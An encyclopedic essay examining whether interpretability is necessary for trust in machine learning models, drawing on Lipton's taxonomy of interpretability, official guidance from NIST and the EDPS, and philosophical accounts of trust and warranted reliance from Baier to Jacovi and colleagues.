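# Is interpretability a prerequisite for trust in machine learning systems?

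## The claim and the terms it uses

Many researchers, companies and public bodies hold that people must be able to understand a machine learning model before they can trust it. This prerequisite claim is a common reason for working on interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output (many authors prefer "explainability"). Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on the meanings of "understand", "trust" and "must", which its supporters seldom define.

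In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Most of the debate has concerned supervised models, which learn from examples that come with the right answer. Google's advice to developers, *Responsible AI practices*, uses the example of a shoe detector; the numbers here are invented. Engineers collect 10,000 photographs from a stock library, label each one "shoe" or "no shoe", and set 2,000 of them aside. During training, a program runs through the other 8,000 repeatedly, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that more of its answers match the labels. The engineers then test the finished model on the 2,000 photographs they set aside. If it labels 1,900 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 95%.

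The engineers know from this figure how often the detector is right about pictures from that library, but not how it gets from a picture to an answer. They may be unable to find out by inspecting the model. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, can have millions of parameters, and no single one need stand for anything recognizable, such as laces. The model is a black box in the sense that the engineers can see what goes in and what comes out, and can even print out every parameter, without understanding what happens in between. The 95% figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of picture. Google warns that a detector whose training photographs all came from a stock library may do much worse on snapshots from people's phones.

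### What counts as interpretable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) criticized machine learning papers for often calling models interpretable without defining the word. He sorted the meanings in use into two families, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model itself works. A post hoc explanation accounts for an output after the fact, without revealing the whole mechanism.

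Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to how it was trained. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the answer in a reasonable time. A shoe detector that consisted of four yes-or-no questions (is there a sole? are there laces?) would be simulatable. Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree, which is a branching series of such questions, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though decision trees are often called interpretable in textbooks.

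A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might cover "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton advises against taking the weights of a linear model at face value, even though such a model also seems decomposable. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight appears to measure how much its input counts for or against the answer. But in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine.

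Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on one unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. A model can be transparent at one level but not another. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs keeps its guarantee about training, although nobody could hold the whole model in mind or say what each input means.

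Post hoc explanations take many forms. A diagnostic program might print, next to the word "malignant", the earlier tumours that the model treats as most similar. For an image, a saliency map highlights the pixels whose alteration would most change the output, such as those in the heel of a shoe. These explanations appeal to developers because they can be added to a black box without reducing its accuracy. People explain themselves in much the same way, without anyone inspecting their brains. Lipton also warned that a developer who tunes explanations until users like them may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

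### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

To call interpretability a prerequisite for trust is to claim that it is necessary, meaning that trust cannot occur without it. This is different from claiming that interpretability is sufficient, meaning that it guarantees trust. A ticket, for example, is necessary for boarding a plane but not sufficient, because the airline also requires a passport. A readable model that performs badly, such as a straight-line formula for a curved relationship, shows only that interpretability is not sufficient for trust, so it does not refute the claim. To refute it, a critic needs a case of trust without interpretability. Evidence that interpretability helps is not enough to establish the claim.

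In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen collected statements of the claim to argue against it. Been Kim wrote in a 2015 doctoral thesis that "ML systems must be transparent to earn experts' trust". A 2018 editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening up algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step" for trust, and a 2019 survey of the field by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso used the word "indispensable". Google's advice to developers, as quoted by Shen, called interpretability "crucial" to trusting AI systems. Lipton adds a much-cited 2016 paper, "Why Should I Trust You?", in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. According to Lipton, they too treated interpretability as a prerequisite for trust, by which they meant faith in a model's performance.

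Shen also counts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the supporters, based on a draft report by two researchers, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021). The draft listed explainability with accuracy and reliability among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and called such characteristics "necessary". NIST withdrew it in January 2023. The agency's risk management framework, published the same year and now under revision, is more guarded. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), includes "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven headings, but calls only "valid and reliable" a "necessary condition" and adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. NIST does say that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability "presupposes transparency". By transparency it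 means that the people who deal with a system can get information about it, such as what data it was trained on, what it is for and who decided to deploy it, and a company could supply much of this for a black box.

The closest thing to a current official endorsement of the claim comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Section 4 of its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) is headed "Interpretability and explainability as sine qua non", meaning an indispensable condition. The summary says that the two "condition compliance" with every provision the guidance covers, including fairness, accuracy and security. But this concerns compliance with data protection law, and an institution could comply and still be untrustworthy on other grounds. Blunt recent statements about trust itself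 come only from unofficial sources, such as *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the AI site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The post says that "without sufficient explainability, AI cannot become a trusted technology" in decision-making. A disclaimer states that the opinion is not the OECD's.

These bodies also define their terms differently. NIST uses explainability for how a system reached a decision and interpretability for why. A National Law Review summary of the EDPS guidance reverses this, using interpretability for how the model operates and explainability for why it produces a given result. Google now defines interpretability as "the level to which we can question, understand, and trust an AI system". On that definition, a system must be interpretable to some degree to be trusted, but only because the definition includes trust.

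### What is trust?

Lipton responded to papers that called interpretability a prerequisite for trust by asking what trust is. If it is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be "demonstrably trustworthy", and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Anyone who finds that answer inadequate must mean something else by trust, and Lipton considers several possibilities.

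Trust might be a feeling. A person may be more at ease with a model they understand well, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. If trust is this feeling, interpretability could matter a great deal to it without having any bearing on whether the model works.

Trust might also mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives and in the real conditions of use, where these differ from the ones in training. Someone who wants to use the shoe detector to sort phone snapshots has reason to worry, even if it scores well on stock photographs. Lipton's own example is a model that forecasts crime rates to help police decide where to send officers. The police may trust the forecasts to be accurate but not trust the model to account for racial bias in the data, or for its own part in a cycle of over-policing some neighbourhoods and imprisoning more of their residents.

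Trust might also mean being willing to hand over control. It then matters which examples the model gets right as well as how many. Lipton reasons that if the model makes mistakes on the same cases as people, giving up control isn't expected to make results worse, but if it fails on cases people find easy, it may always be worth supervising. Philosophers have other accounts of trust, many of which require more than the expectation of a good result.

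Lipton thinks the popularity of interpretability is a clue to which sense people intend. The standard scores require only a model's predictions and the right answers, so people who have the scores and still ask for an interpretation presumably want something the scores leave out. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and lawful as well as to select productive staff, but nobody knows how to express ethics or lawfulness as a quantity for a computer to maximise. This is a good explanation of why people ask for interpretability, but it does not establish that they need it. The buyer with the phone snapshots could label a few hundred of them and test the detector on those, and Lipton accepts that better measures of performance would capture some of what the current scores miss.

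### Three readings of the claim

The claim that interpretability is a prerequisite for trust could be about whether people trust a system, whether the system is trustworthy, or whether people's trust is warranted, which depends on their grounds for it. Different evidence would count in each case.

On the psychological reading, the claim is that people will not trust what they cannot understand. Kim's phrase about earning the trust of experts suggests this reading, as does a NIST news item about draft principles for explainable AI, which includes the question, about explanations, "why else would we trust AI's decisions?" In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) attributes the claim to a fictional researcher whose neural network detects cancer correctly but whose medical colleagues insist on knowing why. Testing the claim requires observing what people do, and as a general rule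 it is false. Shen observes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, and over time learn to trust the device. A narrower claim might be true, such as that radiologists adopt a cancer detector more readily when it comes with explanations, and researchers can test that by giving explanations to some users and not to others. Lipton complained in 2017 that few people in machine learning had bothered to ask doctors what they wanted. Even good evidence that doctors refuse to use unexplained systems would not show whether they are right to refuse.

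On the constitutive reading, a system must be interpretable to be trustworthy because interpretability is part of what trustworthiness is, much as having working brakes is part of being roadworthy. Stanton and Jensen's draft fits this reading, since it separates a system's technical trustworthiness from the user's trust and places explainability with the system. Experiments on users cannot settle whether the reading is correct, because that depends on what a given task demands. Two shoe detectors might give the same answer for every possible photograph, though one is a short list of rules and the other a black box. The constitutive reading implies that at most the list of rules is trustworthy, even though the black box would never make a mistake that the rules would not. That is hard to believe about shoe detection. It is easier to believe about lending, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity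 Act, as Shen notes, requires a creditor who turns an applicant down to identify the main factors behind the decision. A lender whose model cannot supply those factors has failed at part of the job. The reading is therefore more plausible where giving reasons is part of the task, and much less so elsewhere.

On the epistemic reading, a black box may be entirely trustworthy, but nobody can know that without interpretability, so trust in it is not warranted. This is probably the most natural way to read the editorial's "necessary first step". NIST makes the weaker claim that knowing is hard rather than impossible, saying of accuracy, security and fairness that it is "difficult to determine whether an opaque system possesses such characteristics". The dispute is over whether tests and a track record are enough to justify trust. Defenders of the epistemic reading need examples of failures that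 reasonable testing would miss and an understanding of the model would catch, while opponents need cases in which behaviour alone justified trust. Shen is firmly an opponent, and argues that the ability to run a model at will is enough to evaluate it.

Patients trust pacemakers and electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, but the engineers who designed them do know. These examples show that the person who trusts a device need not understand it, but not that trust would be warranted if nobody did. The people who built a deep neural network may understand it no better than a patient understands a pacemaker.

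## Trust and mere reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. A patient with an implanted pacemaker has little choice but to rely on it, with or without confidence in the device. Most philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance, but they disagree about what it adds, and this disagreement affects whether interpretability is a prerequisite for trust. If trusting means believing in someone's good motives, a person may first need to know something about those motives, but they may not need that knowledge if trusting means no longer worrying about a device.

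Three cases help to compare the accounts. A shelf holds heavy books above a desk. A pacemaker keeps a patient's heart in rhythm. A diagnostic model, a deep neural network that nobody understands, reads a hospital's chest scans and flags those that show signs of cancer.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by the philosopher Annette Baier. Baier observed that we are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but may feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us. In her example, Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not on his goodwill towards them. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which involves giving them the power to do harm and assuming that they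 will not use it.

If a shelf collapses, its owner has reason to be annoyed, but no reason to feel betrayed unless the joiner skimped on the screws. A patient whose pacemaker fails early might say that it let them down, but any betrayal would be by the manufacturer, or by a clinic that skipped a check. When a diagnostic model misses a tumour, any betrayal would likewise be by the people responsible for it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on trust, notes the philosophical view that it makes no sense to speak of current AI betraying us, because it is not conscious. On Baier's account, trust depends on goodwill, so nobody can properly trust the model. Engineers could work out the role of every parameter and this would still be true, because understanding the model would not give it goodwill.

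According to *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, a paper in *Minds and Machines*, whether people feel betrayed by a machine depends on why they think it failed. Someone who believes it chose to fail may feel betrayed, even if that belief is mistaken. Betrayal can therefore be used to test either whether a person trusts something or whether that trust makes sense. A person could feel betrayed by the diagnostic model, and so count as trusting it, even if that trust did not make sense.

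Everyday speech counts against restricting trust to beings with goodwill. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to commentators, points out that people say they trust their own car, because it is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. If nobody can trust a car, these people are mistaken about their own attitudes, and anyone who holds this view needs to explain the mistake. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute explains it by arguing that we speak of trusting cars and pets only to the extent that we treat them as human-like, and that nobody would say they trust the bus they are taking. The claim about buses is doubtful, since a passenger might well say they no longer trust a bus after seeing its brakes fail.

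### Goodwill, commitment and ability

Karen Jones developed the idea of goodwill further in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). On Jones's account, to trust someone is to be optimistic about their goodwill and competence in some matter, and to expect that they will be moved to come through by the thought that we are counting on them. A surgeon who takes extra care because a frightened patient depends on the operation fits this description. The shelf and the pacemaker do not fit it, nor does the diagnostic model, which gives the same output for a scan whoever is depending on it. Trust in this sense requires some understanding of the trusted party's motives, and the model has no motives to understand.

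Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) defines trust without reference to goodwill. Trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate where there is no commitment. Hawley gives the example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but nobody has promised any, so the person does no wrong by finishing the lunch one day.

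A shelf makes no commitments, though the shop that sold it may have guaranteed that it would hold 40 kilograms. Similarly, people at the manufacturer, the software company and the hospital make the commitments about the pacemaker and the diagnostic model. The doctoral thesis *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025) allows for trust in the system itself, if the system includes both the tool and the people behind it. The system's trustworthiness then depends partly on how those people represent what it can do. A doctor who trusts the company in this way has to know what it promised and whether it tends to keep its promises, neither of which requires knowing how the network gets from a scan to a diagnosis.

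*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that reserving trust for people also limits our ability to distrust things. A nurse who thinks a heart monitor is giving false readings would seem to distrust it, but on Hawley's definition the nurse can distrust only the people who made commitments about it. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion avoid this problem by assigning obligations to artefacts themselves. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains their view, an artificial system has one function that comes from its designers' intentions and another that comes from a history of successful performance. It is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to fulfil the obligations that follow from these functions. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness but is not required. All three objects could qualify as trustworthy. People would need evidence of the model's dispositions, and the epistemic reading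 of the prerequisite claim raises the question of whether they can get it without understanding the model.

Researchers who measure trust often use a model from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They held that this willingness depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). They were writing about colleagues and managers. Of these three qualities, a shelf has at most ability, and only in the sense that it can bear a load. A pacemaker also has ability, but a patient who considers benevolence or integrity will be thinking about its manufacturer.

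The hospital can test the diagnostic model's ability, while benevolence has no obvious counterpart in a model. Integrity is harder to dismiss because the model, though it has no principles, uses some features of a patient's record and not others, and a doctor might reasonably object if it gave weight to the patient's type of insurance. Of the ingredients in these accounts, integrity comes closest to a demand for interpretability that makes sense for a machine. Even so, the hospital could learn something about which features the model uses by changing the insurance entry and seeing whether the diagnosis changed.

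The philosopher Mark Ryan thinks we should not use the word "trust" for AI. His paper *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that AI fails affective accounts of trust because it has no emotions, and normative accounts because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI satisfies what Ryan calls the rational account, but he regards that as a form of reliance, not trust. If he is right, the claim that trust requires interpretability should be restated as a claim about reliance, and its supporters would have to show that people cannot sensibly rely on a model they do not understand.

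### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen's account, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), suits objects much better. For Nguyen, to trust something is to put questions about its reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold, and is free to think about the next move. Nguyen also explains why it can be fitting to feel betrayed when such a thing fails. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* reports Nguyen's view that people who trust something in this way have made it part of their own agency, so its failure feels different from an ordinary shock.

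The owner of the shelf trusts it when they sit down at the desk without looking up. The difference between this trust and reliance is clearer with the pacemaker. Shen's heart patients rely on the device as heavily on the first day as they do a year later, but they stop checking their pulse by hand only later. A radiologist might change in the same way with the diagnostic model, rereading every scan in the first month and eventually only the ones the model flags.

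This change doesn't require the radiologist to understand the model. Nguyen's account therefore counts against the psychological reading of the prerequisite claim, that people will not trust what they cannot understand. It doesn't settle whether the radiologist was wise to stop rereading, because a person can have an unquestioning attitude towards something that is about to fail.

### Baron's argument

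Some of these accounts do not apply to the diagnostic model, and others apply without requiring anyone to understand how it works. The philosopher Sam Baron generalizes this pattern in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), concluding that explainability is not necessary for the trust in AI "that matters". On Baron's view, explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but those kinds are not appropriate for AI, and the appropriate kinds do not require it.

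Baron explained the argument in an interview on ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). The paper distinguishes seven notions of trust, some strong and some moderate. The strong notions are interpersonal. For example, someone who asks a friend to look after their cat may count on the friend to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. Baron says this trust is reasonable only if the person understands why the friend acts as they do. In Baron's view, the AI systems now in general use do not have minds capable of moral beliefs or goodwill, so trusting them in the strong sense is a mistake, however well anyone can explain them.

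One moderate notion of trust is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Another is trust as discretionary authority, which means handing over a decision that would normally be one's own, as when a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. A person who trusts a machine in this way expects it to do its job and thinks it ought to, in the sense that a car under warranty ought to start. If the machine fails, the moral complaint is against the people who designed it badly or released it too soon.

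Baron argues that neither reliance on a system nor moderate trust in it requires an explanation of how it works. To decide whether to rely on a diagnostic system, people can measure its accuracy by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have, and can repeat the comparison in America, Australia and Europe, without examining the system's inner workings. Baron also denies that anyone needs to be able to explain the system. Suppose a person finds an alien device in a field, and it keeps producing recipes that suit their taste. After enough good recipes, it is reasonable for them to rely on the device, even if nobody could explain it in principle. Moderate trust is reliance combined with a decision to stop questioning the system. People often make that decision for practical reasons, and good evidence that the system works well over time can justify it. Baron accepts that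 an explanation would make reliance easier, but denies that it is strictly required.

The recipe device is an easy case because its owner learns within an hour whether a recipe was good, and a bad one spoils only one dinner. A missed tumour may not come to light for years, and by then the hospital may have bought new scanners, so a diagnostic model's track record is much harder to build up to the standard in the story. This difficulty in collecting evidence would also affect a fully understood model, though less severely, so it does not show that explanation is necessary.

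The premise about strong trust can also be challenged. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on military and other human-machine teams, points out that people trust one another in every ordinary sense of the word although "humans are fundamentally opaque". The cat's owner cannot look inside the friend's head, and judges the friend's motives from their past behaviour and what they say. This objection leaves Baron's conclusion intact, because if even strong trust does not require transparency, the claim that interpretability is a prerequisite for trust is weaker still. Baron's conclusion depends more on the premise that AI lacks a suitable mind, which Baron limits to present systems. If a machine had real attitudes towards its users, people could trust it in the strong sense, and on Baron's view they would then need to understand why it acted as it did.

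Ning Fan replied in the same journal with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), which holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson then defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable AI is stronger than Fan allows. Robertson summarises Baron as claiming that people can appropriately trust such systems "given a sound inductive basis", meaning good enough evidence from past performance.

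The dispute is hard to resolve without saying why opacity would disqualify a system. Opacity might weaken the evidence that the system will keep working. Without knowing why a model has succeeded so far, nobody can be sure which changes in its circumstances would make it fail. This worry is serious for the diagnostic model but slight for a device that always does the same job in the same conditions, so it would justify a demand for explanation only in some settings. Alternatively, being explainable might be part of being trustworthy, however good the evidence of performance. This is the constitutive reading of the prerequisite claim, which was hard to believe about the two shoe detectors that always gave the same answer. Defending Fan's conclusion for all AI systems seems to require this reading, since the evidence about some simple systems could be very good.

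### Motives and institutions

Warren von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) gives a fuller argument that trust requires transparency, starting from Baier's idea of goodwill. Von Eschenbach argues that competence is enough for reliance but not for trust. A customer relies on a barista to make the right drink, for example, but doesn't need to trust them. Trusting someone to do something requires good reason to believe that they are competent and would act on one's behalf.

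Acting on someone's behalf includes acting in keeping with their values. In von Eschenbach's example, an investor committed to fighting climate change gives money to a broker, who earns a good return by knowingly buying shares in fossil fuel companies. The investor could justifiably feel betrayed despite the profit, because how and why the broker acted also mattered. Von Eschenbach infers that people cannot judge someone trustworthy without some insight into how and why that person acts. Since a deep neural network provides no such insight, trust in it would not be fitting even if it were more reliable than a doctor.

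The insight von Eschenbach has in mind is fairly modest. A patient wants to know that the doctor's reasons for a treatment are competent and take the patient's interests into account, and can know this without studying the biology of the disease. The equivalent for a machine is an understandable reason for the particular decision. This doesn't require a full description of the network's calculations, just as understanding the broker's reasons doesn't require a diagram of the broker's brain.

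The broker example supports this conclusion less than it first appears to. The investor could discover the fossil fuel shares from an account statement, which lists the broker's trades but not the reasons for them. Von Eschenbach's main example of a harmful algorithm raises the same problem. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Other researchers have disputed the finding of racial bias, as von Eschenbach notes, but comparing scores with later offences was enough to raise the concern. Motives do seem to matter in new circumstances. A broker who avoids oil companies only because they are doing badly will buy their shares when the price recovers, but until then the investor's statements would look the same whatever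 the broker's motive. The argument is therefore strongest when someone has to predict what a person or a system will do in conditions the record does not cover.

Von Eschenbach argues that people should place their trust in the whole socio-technical system, meaning the technology and the people and organisations that make, run and oversee it. Methods for explaining neural networks have had limited success and often produce accounts that only specialists can follow, so most people will have to depend on someone else's judgment. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician, "who presumably can understand" why the model gave its result. The patient can be justified in trusting this arrangement without understanding the model at all, and von Eschenbach does not conclude that hospitals should give up on black boxes.

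Much of this argument depends on the word "presumably". Unlike the chain of trust behind a pacemaker, the one behind a deep neural network may end with people who know only how well the model has performed. If that is enough for them, transparency was not necessary, and if it is not, the patient's trust in the doctor depends on expertise that nobody has. Von Eschenbach also recommends audits and institutional standards that protect the people an organisation serves, and not all of these require someone at the end of the chain to understand how the model works internally.

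A version of this problem arises in science. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that modern research depends on trust between scientists, because no member of a large team can check everything the others do. On this view, such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Koskinen argues that AI tools make this difficult because they are opaque by nature, and scientists seem unable to take full responsibility for something they cannot understand. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen overlooks how much of science can use AI without raising this problem. A laboratory that publishes its tests and answers for its errors does seem accountable to colleagues, even if it uses a tool it does not fully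 understand.

Institutions may also be able to give people reasons for a decision when the model is opaque. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters, and that organisations can keep this ability while using opaque systems if they give AI the right role. A radiologist who uses the model's flags only to decide which scans to read first can still point to a shadow on the image when a patient asks about the diagnosis. Baron's example from the ABC interview illustrates the wrong role. If a government agency uses a system it does not understand to work out that someone owes it money, officials can tell that person little more than that the AI worked it out.

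### When explanation fails

All of this assumes that an existing explanation can be conveyed to the person who needs it. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that it often cannot, and that people may have to trust a system precisely because explanation has failed. They model explanation as a search. The explainer and the listener each have a network of concepts, and to explain a new concept the explainer must find one they share and build a path from it to the new one. An engineer explaining a random forest, a model that pools the answers of many decision trees, to a doctor might do well to start from the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, but may not think of that before the consultation ends.

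In the simplest version of the model, the explainer tries concepts one at a time in random order. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is about N/(K + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts who shares 29 of them needs roughly 10 attempts on average, while one who shares only 2 needs 100. Knowing more makes the task harder if the overlap stays the same, so an explainer with 3,000 concepts and 29 shared ones also needs 100 attempts.

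Neither party knows how much their concepts overlap, and each failed explanation is evidence that the overlap is smaller than they had hoped. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 100 points, each attempt subtracts 15, and the listener starts out thinking every amount of overlap is equally likely. The first attempt has an even chance of success, so it is worth 50 points on average. After one failure the next attempt is worth about 33, then 25, 20, 17 and 14. Since 14 is less than 15, the listener should give up after five failures, even if the sixth attempt would have found a shared concept. Both people are rational and honest, and want the explanation to succeed. A listener who starts out confident that they have plenty in common will persist for longer.

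The model makes explaining easier than it really is in some ways and harder in others. The listener accepts any path from a shared concept, however long, which real listeners don't. But the explainer learns nothing from a failed attempt about which concepts to try next, whereas a good teacher begins by asking what the student already knows. The result also concerns only passing on an explanation that the explainer already has. A company that does not understand its own neural network has the more basic problem of finding an explanation, and the model does not show that researchers could never solve it.

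Even with these limits, Truong and colleagues make a good case that users often cannot be required to understand a system before trusting it. They regard trust as a lesser substitute for understanding, since a doctor who accepts a result on trust can use it but cannot connect it with other knowledge, adapt it to an unusual patient or teach it to a student. Trust also lets people take in ideas that do not yet fit with anything they know. It is most dangerous with large language models, which can produce fluent but false explanations. People who find these satisfying may ask for fewer explanations later. Truong and colleagues propose independent verification within each field of use, so that people come to trust an AI system because of its record, as they trust a calculator. The word "inevitable" in the title thus describes the need for trust, and people may have no alternative to trusting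 a system that does not deserve it.

### Questioning and trusting at once

Even an explanation that reaches the user may be hard to combine with trust. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanation and trust call for incompatible attitudes. An explanation is useful to decision-makers only if they examine it critically, which means keeping open the question of whether the system is right. Trust, in Nguyen's sense, means putting that question out of mind. Suppose the diagnostic model highlights the part of each scan that most affected its output. A radiologist who checks whether the highlighted patch looks like a tumour is not trusting the model on that scan. An essay in Tech Policy Press' *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies* goes further, saying that one kind of trust, the moral trust of an individual who cares only about results,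 "actively resists transparency".

Questioning and trusting conflict less if they happen at different times. Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), argued that explainability fosters trust only if it justifies a belief that the system is trustworthy and also helps lead people to rely on the system without monitoring it. On this view, people use the explanation first and trust the system afterwards, much as the heart patients checked their pulse before they stopped worrying. This order works well for understanding the model as a whole, which a hospital could do before using it, but badly for explanations of individual outputs, because each scan comes with a new explanation that nobody has examined yet. A hospital that wants its radiologists to study every explanation is asking them to be vigilant, and should probably not describe its aim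 as trust.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* points out that explanations will not solve the problem of trust unless people trust the explanations as well as the system. The paper adds that users may sometimes find a system more trustworthy without explanations, because they take the absence as an honest sign that they must judge some things for themselves.

*Attitudinal Tensions* suggests another solution, which is to give the two attitudes to different people. A hospital's review team could examine the explanations and look for faults, while the radiologists used the model without questioning it. Pacemakers involve a similar division of labour, in which engineers and regulators scrutinise the device and patients simply rely on it. But many organisations justify their use of AI by saying that a person checks each decision, and a radiologist who has stopped questioning the model provides little check.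 In that case the explanations may still help investigators work out what went wrong after a patient has been harmed.

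## When trust is warranted

Whether a radiologist can safely stop rereading the scans that a diagnostic model leaves unflagged depends partly on what the radiologist is counting on the model to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is generally a relation with three parts, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. A patient can trust a surgeon to remove an appendix without trusting them to do a tax return. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel similarly defined trust in medical AI as giving a system discretion over a specific task. The panel agreed that people should promote only warranted trust.

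### Contracts and vulnerability

Several later accounts, including Shen's, build on *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues. That paper uses the word "contract" for whatever a person counts on a model to do, such as labelling scans correctly or keeping patients' data private. The idea comes from Hawley's account of trust, and Jacovi and colleagues like the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. Under the paper's definitions, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does.

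A person is vulnerable only if an outcome they would regret is possible. A loan officer who uses a model's credit scores risks lending to an applicant who has a good score but defaults. An officer who thought the scores could never be wrong, or who did not care about defaults, would have no need to trust them. For the same reason, Jacovi and colleagues reject experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, because someone who already knows the answer and loses nothing if the model is wrong does not depend on it.

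Even trust that a model is "correct" needs a more precise contract. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and its credit model is right about only half of all applicants. An explanation then reveals that the model is right about 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the lender can now trust it on salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case, without the numbers, to argue that trusting a model to be correct means knowing what distinguishes the cases it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. The lender could have learned this by calculating the accuracy for each group separately, so the case supports precise contracts more than it supports explanations.

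### What makes trust warranted

Trust can be warranted in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it justified if it is rational, for instance because there is good evidence for it, and well-grounded if the trusted party really is trustworthy. If an honest trial makes a diagnostic model look accurate by chance, a hospital that buys the model because of the trial has justified trust in a model that does not work. Its trust would be well-grounded but not justified if it bought a good model because of the branding.

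Jacovi and colleagues propose that trust in a model is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They describe a user who trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but the user would trust a much worse model just as much if it had the same interface. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current model is excellent. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

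Ferrario and Loi point out that this test doesn't settle how much trust is right. A radiologist's trust in a model might drop only from complete to almost complete if the model began to miss half of all tumours. That trust would respond to the model's performance but still be far too high. Ferrario and Loi therefore want trust to be justified as well as warranted in the causal sense.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic grounds

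Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. One is the model's reasoning, which they call the source of intrinsic trust. To have this kind of trust, a person must understand how the model reaches its outputs, and this must match their prior idea of how it should. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies in support of a claim. The patient doesn't need to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and agree with the doctor. Similarly, a person may only need to know something limited about a model, such as that its outputs don't depend on the number of commas in a text. But a person with no idea of what counts as good reasoning in the field cannot gain intrinsic trust even from a very simple model. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer drug and still be unable to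 tell whether it uses the right criteria.

Extrinsic trust comes from a model's behaviour, either on a test set or in actual use. People trust doctors in a similar way when they rely on a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a medical school with demanding exams. Extrinsic trust can also come from the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. If an engineer studies a diagnostic model's reasoning and approves of it, a patient who hears about this has extrinsic grounds for trust, because the patient is relying on the engineer's verdict without understanding the model.

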